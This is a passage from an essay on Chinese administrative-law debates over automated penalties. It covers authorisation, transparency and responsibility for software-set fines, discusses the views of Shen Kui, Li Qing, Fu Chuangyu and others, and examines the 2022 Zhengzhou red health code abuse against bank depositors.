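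The criteria are self-regulation of the kind Shen describes, and they should help here. The bureau's superiors want its officers to treat similar factories alike, and a fixed formula makes it harder to favour a large local taxpayer. Such favouritism was one of Shen's complaints about social credit. Liu Xing agrees that digital tools can make discretion more consistent, but warns that they can sacrifice justice in the individual case and that officials come to rely on them. If the formula has no entry for a factory that reported its own leak, the officer may sign the figure anyway. The bureau's superiors are unlikely to notice, because the fines will look consistent.

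Shen's proposals on rulemaking would help at the drafting stage by having the bureau publish the draft weights, group the comments and explain which it had accepted. Yet the 2017 revisions do not require this, because they do not cover the lower-ranking documents in which agencies usually put such criteria. Article 34 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires agencies to publish their criteria for setting penalties, but publishing them does not oblige the bureau to defend the weights it chose.

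Once fined, the factory can sue and also ask the court to review the criteria, which the Administrative Litigation Law expressly allows for documents of this rank. But according to Shen, the court would ask only whether the criteria conflict with higher law. A formula that produced fines above 1 million yuan would fail, while one that gave absurd weight to a ten-year-old offence might survive. The factory may do better to challenge the fine itself, since the same law lets a court overturn an individual decision that is "obviously inappropriate". A judge could then reject the fine without ruling on the formula.

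Neither route helps much if the program departs from the published criteria. For example, it might count another company's offences against the factory because the two have similar names. The criteria would be lawful, and a superior who checked only the document would find nothing wrong. The factory could spot the error only if it saw the inputs and how the program calculated the total. The Administrative Penalty Law requires the bureau to state the facts, reasons and legal basis before it imposes a penalty, but a bureau might claim that the total and the article number are enough. The Shanghai valuation case supports disclosing the calculation while the factory can still contest it. Zhang Qingbo wants the software itself to include a stage for hearing the affected person.

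Outside review is therefore most needed where the bureau has no reason of its own to look for the error. In his writings on AI codes and rulemaking, Shen does not settle who should compensate the factory if the program overcharges it, or whether the bureau could pass the cost on to the supplier.

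## Where other administrative lawyers differ: authorisation, transparency and responsibility

Shen Kui leaves open who should pay when a program overcharges a factory. Other Chinese lawyers have argued about that, about who must approve the use of a program, and about what an agency must tell the people affected. Much of this writing uses automatic traffic fines as its example because they are so common. China Daily's *Red light for misuse of traffic cameras* reports that traffic fines in China came to around 300 billion yuan in 2020, and that a police ministry notice warned against cameras becoming "tools for imposing fines".

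### Who must approve the machine

In August 2020, while the legislature was revising the Administrative Penalty Law, a legal newspaper reported Shen Kui's suggestions under a headline calling for more public participation and for caution about evidence from electronic devices. Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础* ("The basis of legitimacy for automated administration"), cites that report as an example of the view that particular kinds of automation, such as monitoring equipment, need specific authorisation. Shen Kui therefore probably wanted a specific legal basis for cameras, but the citation does not show what he thinks of a program that goes on to impose the fine.

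Li, a researcher at Nanjing University, asks whether a system goes beyond the power the legislature has given the agency. It does if the agency no longer controls the decision, or if automation interferes with people's rights in a new way. A program that suggests a fine after an officer has entered the facts meets neither condition, so the agency may adopt it after an internal review. Shenzhen's instant approvals replace the official, but they benefit applicants and spare them paperwork, so the applicant's consent is enough.

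Systems that burden people need a basis in legislation. For a traffic camera, which collects personal information, Li would accept a legal basis as low as a formal rule made by a ministry or city government. This is lenient, since Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law mentions only laws and administrative regulations. Li reaches this view by reading Article 41 together with a looser phrase in the Personal Information Protection Law, which is a weak reason to relax the stricter text.

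Li argues that the police ministry's 12123 app, on which drivers view recorded offences and pay the fines, needs stronger authorisation because it also erodes procedural rights. A driver may learn of an offence too late to contest it, may keep committing it unknowingly, or may lose the chance to avoid a penalty by moving a badly parked car. Only a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation can authorise this, so the ministry's own 2020 rule on the app is not enough. Drivers' consent cannot replace that authorisation, because few of them read the dozens of clauses in the app's terms. If software imposes the fine with no official involved, Li wants authorisation from the same statute that created the fine, because the agency the legislature chose is no longer really deciding.

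Fu Chuangyu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* ("Classifying when fully automated administration is permissible in the age of AI"), objects that this would require too much legislation and hold back useful systems. Fu, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, asks whether the decision still expresses the agency's will and whether the system can do the work lawfully, competently and fairly. A program that applies a fixed rule can meet both conditions, so it needs only the affected person's informed consent. A program that applies the agency's own criteria for choosing a penalty needs a legal basis, but the State Council or a ministry could supply one by interpreting existing law.

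Fu is strictest about machine learning, because outside firms usually build the models, the training data may be biased, and a prediction based on past cases may miss what is unusual about the present one. Fu would allow such a system only if it is authorised by a statute of the same rank as the one that created the power. The statute must also state the system's purpose, conditions of use and safeguards, including human intervention and risk assessment.

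For a driver who runs a red light, the two schemes work out as follows.

| How the fine comes about | What Li Qing requires | What Fu Chuangyu requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A camera records the offence and an officer decides on the fine | A law, regulation or formal rule that provides for the camera | Nothing further, since an official decides |
| An officer checks the record and the driver settles a fixed fine in the app | A law, administrative regulation or local regulation | The driver's informed consent |
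| Software issues a fixed fine and no officer looks at the case | Authorisation in the statute that created the fine | Informed consent, unless legislation makes automation compulsory |
| Software chooses the amount from the police's written criteria | Authorisation in the statute that created the fine | A legal basis, which a ministry may supply by interpretation |
| A machine-learning model chooses the amount | Authorisation in the statute that created the fine | A statute of the same rank, with purpose, conditions and safeguards |

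Li and Fu disagree about the app itself, as the second row shows. Li treats it as a tool that assists officials, because officials still review the records, while Fu counts it as full automation.

Fu's distinction between fixed rules and discretion is also hard to apply in practice. In 2020 a court in Jiangsu held that a car only partly over the stop line had run the light, because it was already in the way of people crossing. Someone must make that judgement before a program can apply it. An agency can also turn discretion into a fixed rule by coding it that way. A Zhuhai regulation allowed a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for failing to clear the road after an accident, but the police platform was set to impose 500 every time. A court held in 2015 that such a fine was unlawful because the police had not considered the circumstances.

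Consent is the weakest part of the scheme. Fu describes a driver in Chengdu who used a self-service machine because the queue at the counter was long, then complained that the machine had denied him the chance to defend himself. A court in Xi'an treated payment through the app as acceptance of the facts. Fu therefore wants drivers to agree specifically to the automated decision, not just to the app's terms. Many people facing a small fine would still tap whatever button was quickest. Fu would even let consent cover automatic restrictions on people on credit blacklists, reasoning that an official has already decided to list them, but hardly anyone would consent to a restriction such as being kept off a train.

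Fu does not rule out machine learning, and tried the Chinese model DeepSeek on a real pollution case from Gansu. A small company had left about 4,000 tonnes of coal uncovered and then fixed the problem. The model's suggested fine was 65,000 yuan, while the environment bureau had imposed 48,000. Fu considers the two close, but the company would have paid about a third more. Models have improved greatly since then, so doubts about their competence are now weaker, but the need for a legal basis does not depend on how well they perform.

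Shen Kui's published principles would probably put him closer to Li. His table of social credit penalties similarly requires a higher-ranking legal document for harsher measures. He also objected when the Civil Servant Law left another body to decide whom to blacklist, which suggests that he would distrust a ministry that claimed a power to automate through its own interpretation of the law.

### What a fined driver should be told

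Suppose a camera misreads a muddy number plate and the program fines the wrong owner. Shen Weiwei (2019), who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of algorithmic transparency") that publishing the program's code would do little for that owner. The paper defines transparency narrowly as disclosing an algorithm's code, inputs and outputs in advance.

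Such disclosure can be harmful. If an airport explained how it picks passengers for extra checks, terrorists could plan around the method. Google once published how it ranked web pages, and stopped after websites exploited the information. Disclosure may also tell people little. Most people cannot read code, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it. Even experts miss things, as they did with Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in open-source software that went unnoticed for two years although anyone could inspect the code.

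Shen Weiwei's closest example to the muddy plate is the breath test, where the algorithm may be sound but the sensor is worn out or the officer has taken a bribe. Shen Weiwei would therefore rely mainly on audits and liability after something has gone wrong, and reserve advance disclosure for suitable cases such as voting machines. The wrongly fined owner could have the camera tested and the fine cancelled without understanding the software. But few people will go to court over 200 yuan, so a faulty camera could keep producing wrongful fines for a long time.

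An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("Levels of algorithmic transparency"), argues that transparency has value even when it uncovers no error. People who understand how a system judges them can adjust to it and decide whether to trust it, and its operators behave better when others can watch them. After press criticism, for example, the delivery company Meituan disclosed and changed the algorithm that set its riders' delivery times, although legal liability would have been hard to establish.

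An then grades the duties by how strictly the law should enforce them. Publishing source code should be voluntary, but those who decline should explain why. When someone asks for an explanation of a decision, the law should require a reply within a set time but allow some flexibility on technical content. The duty to tell people that an algorithm is deciding should be absolute, because it is easy to meet.

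An agency that hid its use of software would therefore risk losing the fine. The owner could ask the agency, its superior or a court to revoke the fine, and could then demand a decision by a human or by a transparent program. The owner could also ask which facts would have changed the result. In this case the answer would be the plate number, which would expose the mistake.

Chinese courts may be unwilling to order revocation. In a 2017 Shenzhen case that Fu cites, a police platform automatically marked a car as due for scrapping, and the vehicle office declared its plates void without notifying the owner. The court called this a minor procedural breach and held that it did not justify revocation. A judge who took that view would be unlikely to cancel a fine because the police had not disclosed their use of software.

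Zhang Qingbo would add safeguards earlier, before the fine is imposed. The software would send the owner a notice with the time and place of the offence, the rule, the proposed penalty and a link to the photograph, and then wait for a reply. The owner could ask to deal with an official, who would have to check the objection and either accept it or give specific reasons for rejecting it. Officials would have to organise a hearing if the owner asked for one and was legally entitled to it.

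This is the most useful of the three proposals for the muddy plate. The owner opens the photograph, sees someone else's car and objects before owing anything. The proposal takes up officials' time, and Zhang accepts that human supervision slows decisions and does not belong everywhere. A photograph is not enough when the dispute is about a calculation, but Zhang points to a French rule that would help. The rule requires agencies to explain on request, in understandable terms, what data an algorithm used, where the data came from and how much weight each factor carried.

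The judgments Fu collects somewhat qualify Wang Xixin's finding that no citizen has sued over automated administrative decision-making. Drivers have sued over fines they settled through a machine or an app, but they mostly challenged the evidence or the procedure. In one such case in 2019, a Zhejiang court upheld the fine because the driver had received notice of the facts, the legal basis and his rights through the platform.

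Shen Kui's published views fit Zhang's proposal best, though he has not applied them to traffic fines. He wants rulemakers to explain how they handled the public's objections, and Zhang asks much the same of officials in individual cases. Shen also complains that court challenges to rules come too late and examine too little, which is a reason not to rely mainly on remedies afterwards. His account of why AI ethics codes fail suggests that he would expect little from An's voluntary duties unless there was a reason to comply with them.

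### Who answers when the decision moves elsewhere

A fined driver also needs to know who is responsible. Wang Xixin argued in 2025 that shared data and private contractors move power away from the body the law names. Data sharing had this effect in a Changchun case from Fu's collection, where the traffic police had linked their system to a national register of drug users and the system automatically cancelled the driving licences of people on the register. The traffic police formally made each decision, but whoever had entered the name in the register made it in effect, and the police might not have known whether the entry was correct.

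Zhang, who draws on Wang Xixin's earlier work, would limit such links by purpose. Agencies could normally share personal information only to carry out the same statute or pursue the same regulatory aim. For instance, data collected for food safety should not go to the officers who police street trading. Sharing for another purpose would need a law or administrative regulation, or an important public interest that the receiving agency must explain. Where possible, the agency that holds the data should answer a specific query rather than hand over the raw records. This would also make errors easier to trace.

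Contractors gain power because someone has to choose which factors a program counts and how much weight each gets. Zhang sees this as discretion passing from officials to engineers and software developers. Li's example is American police forces that buy crime-prediction products. The police do not fully understand the product and the seller keeps its workings secret, so in many cases the product's output effectively determines the decision.

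Some American scholars conclude that public law cannot be applied to the seller, so the agency must supervise the seller instead. Li answers that an agency that buys a system still makes the decision, so the ordinary rules of public law still bind it. This answer is better for the driver, who can sue the police without finding out who wrote the code. Fu adds that the agency must have taken part in the design, so that the system's settings reflect the agency's will. An agency that bought a system it did not understand would fail this test. That failure should count against the decision, but the agency should remain responsible. Li and Fu do not work out how an agency should recover its losses from the seller.

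Decisions can also move up the hierarchy. Shanghai judges, for example, could not adjust travel bans because the system was run from Beijing. Zhang would allow only governments and their departments at city level or above to introduce such technology, because lower levels may lack the resources to run it properly. Whoever introduced it would have to ensure that it was well designed.

Shen Kui encountered a version of this problem when studying joint punishment. Under his principles, an agency that cancels a licence because of another agency's record would need its own legal basis and a relevant link between the record and the licence. This is an inference from his social credit study, and it does not settle a contractor's obligations.

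### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan caught up in a corruption scandal blocked online withdrawals. Many depositors from outside the area planned to gather in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, on 13 June, according to Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022). Their health codes, phone passes that showed a person's supposed infection risk, turned red when they arrived or even while they were still planning the trip.

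The *Xinmin Evening News* of 15 June 2022 collected depositors' accounts from other Chinese media. One woman set out with a green code and a recent negative test, but her code turned red when she scanned in at Zhengzhou station. She was told to go home or face 14 days of forced quarantine. The reason shown to several depositors was that they had arrived from abroad and were in isolation. Companions who had no money in the banks were unaffected. A man in Beijing got a red code without travelling, after scanning a photograph of the station's registration code posted in a chat group.

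Ming Pao's *Wrongful red codes in Zhengzhou* (2022) reported that more than 1,000 people were affected. On 22 June the city's discipline inspectors announced that officials in its epidemic command had ordered the red codes without authority. The inspectors punished those involved. Such discipline gives depositors no ruling or compensation, and no lawsuit followed.

A clear statute would have helped, but only to a limited extent. Liu Deliang, in *健康码非常态非常用底线不可突破* ("Health codes are not for permanent or general use"), observes that after more than two years no national authority had clearly defined the code's legal status. Fu treats the code as needing statutory authorisation, partly because people could not travel or work without it, although it was voluntary in name. Li's test would probably also require authorisation, since the code restricted people without an official deciding each case.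 But the Zhengzhou officials gave people red codes on a false ground instead of applying the code's rules, and they might have done the same under a statute.

Shen Kui does not appear to have commented publicly on the episode. The red codes would still violate his ban on improper connection, because a dispute with a bank has nothing to do with infection. They would also fail the first step of his proportionality test, since stopping people from complaining is not a legitimate aim of disease control.

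On transparency, the case partly supports Shen Weiwei, because publishing the software would not have exposed the officials. The abuse came to light because people who had not been abroad could see that the reason on the screen was false and that their companions had green codes. Zhang's notice and right to reach an official would have given depositors somewhere to take that evidence, provided the official was independent of those who had given the order. Publicity had some of the effect An expects, though the depositors had to expose the abuse themselves. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* describes strong criticism in the state media, and the punishments followed within days.

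It was unclear at first who was responsible. Tencent and Alibaba had developed the original health code programs, and local epidemic authorities controlled the colours. Pekingnology could attribute the red codes only to "unidentified authorities", so a depositor who wanted to sue that week would have struggled to name a defendant. Officials probably picked out the depositors from bank or police records. If so, Zhang's limit on data sharing would also have applied, because those records were not collected for disease control. But the limit would have depended on the same local officials to obey it, unless an outside body could see what data they were using.
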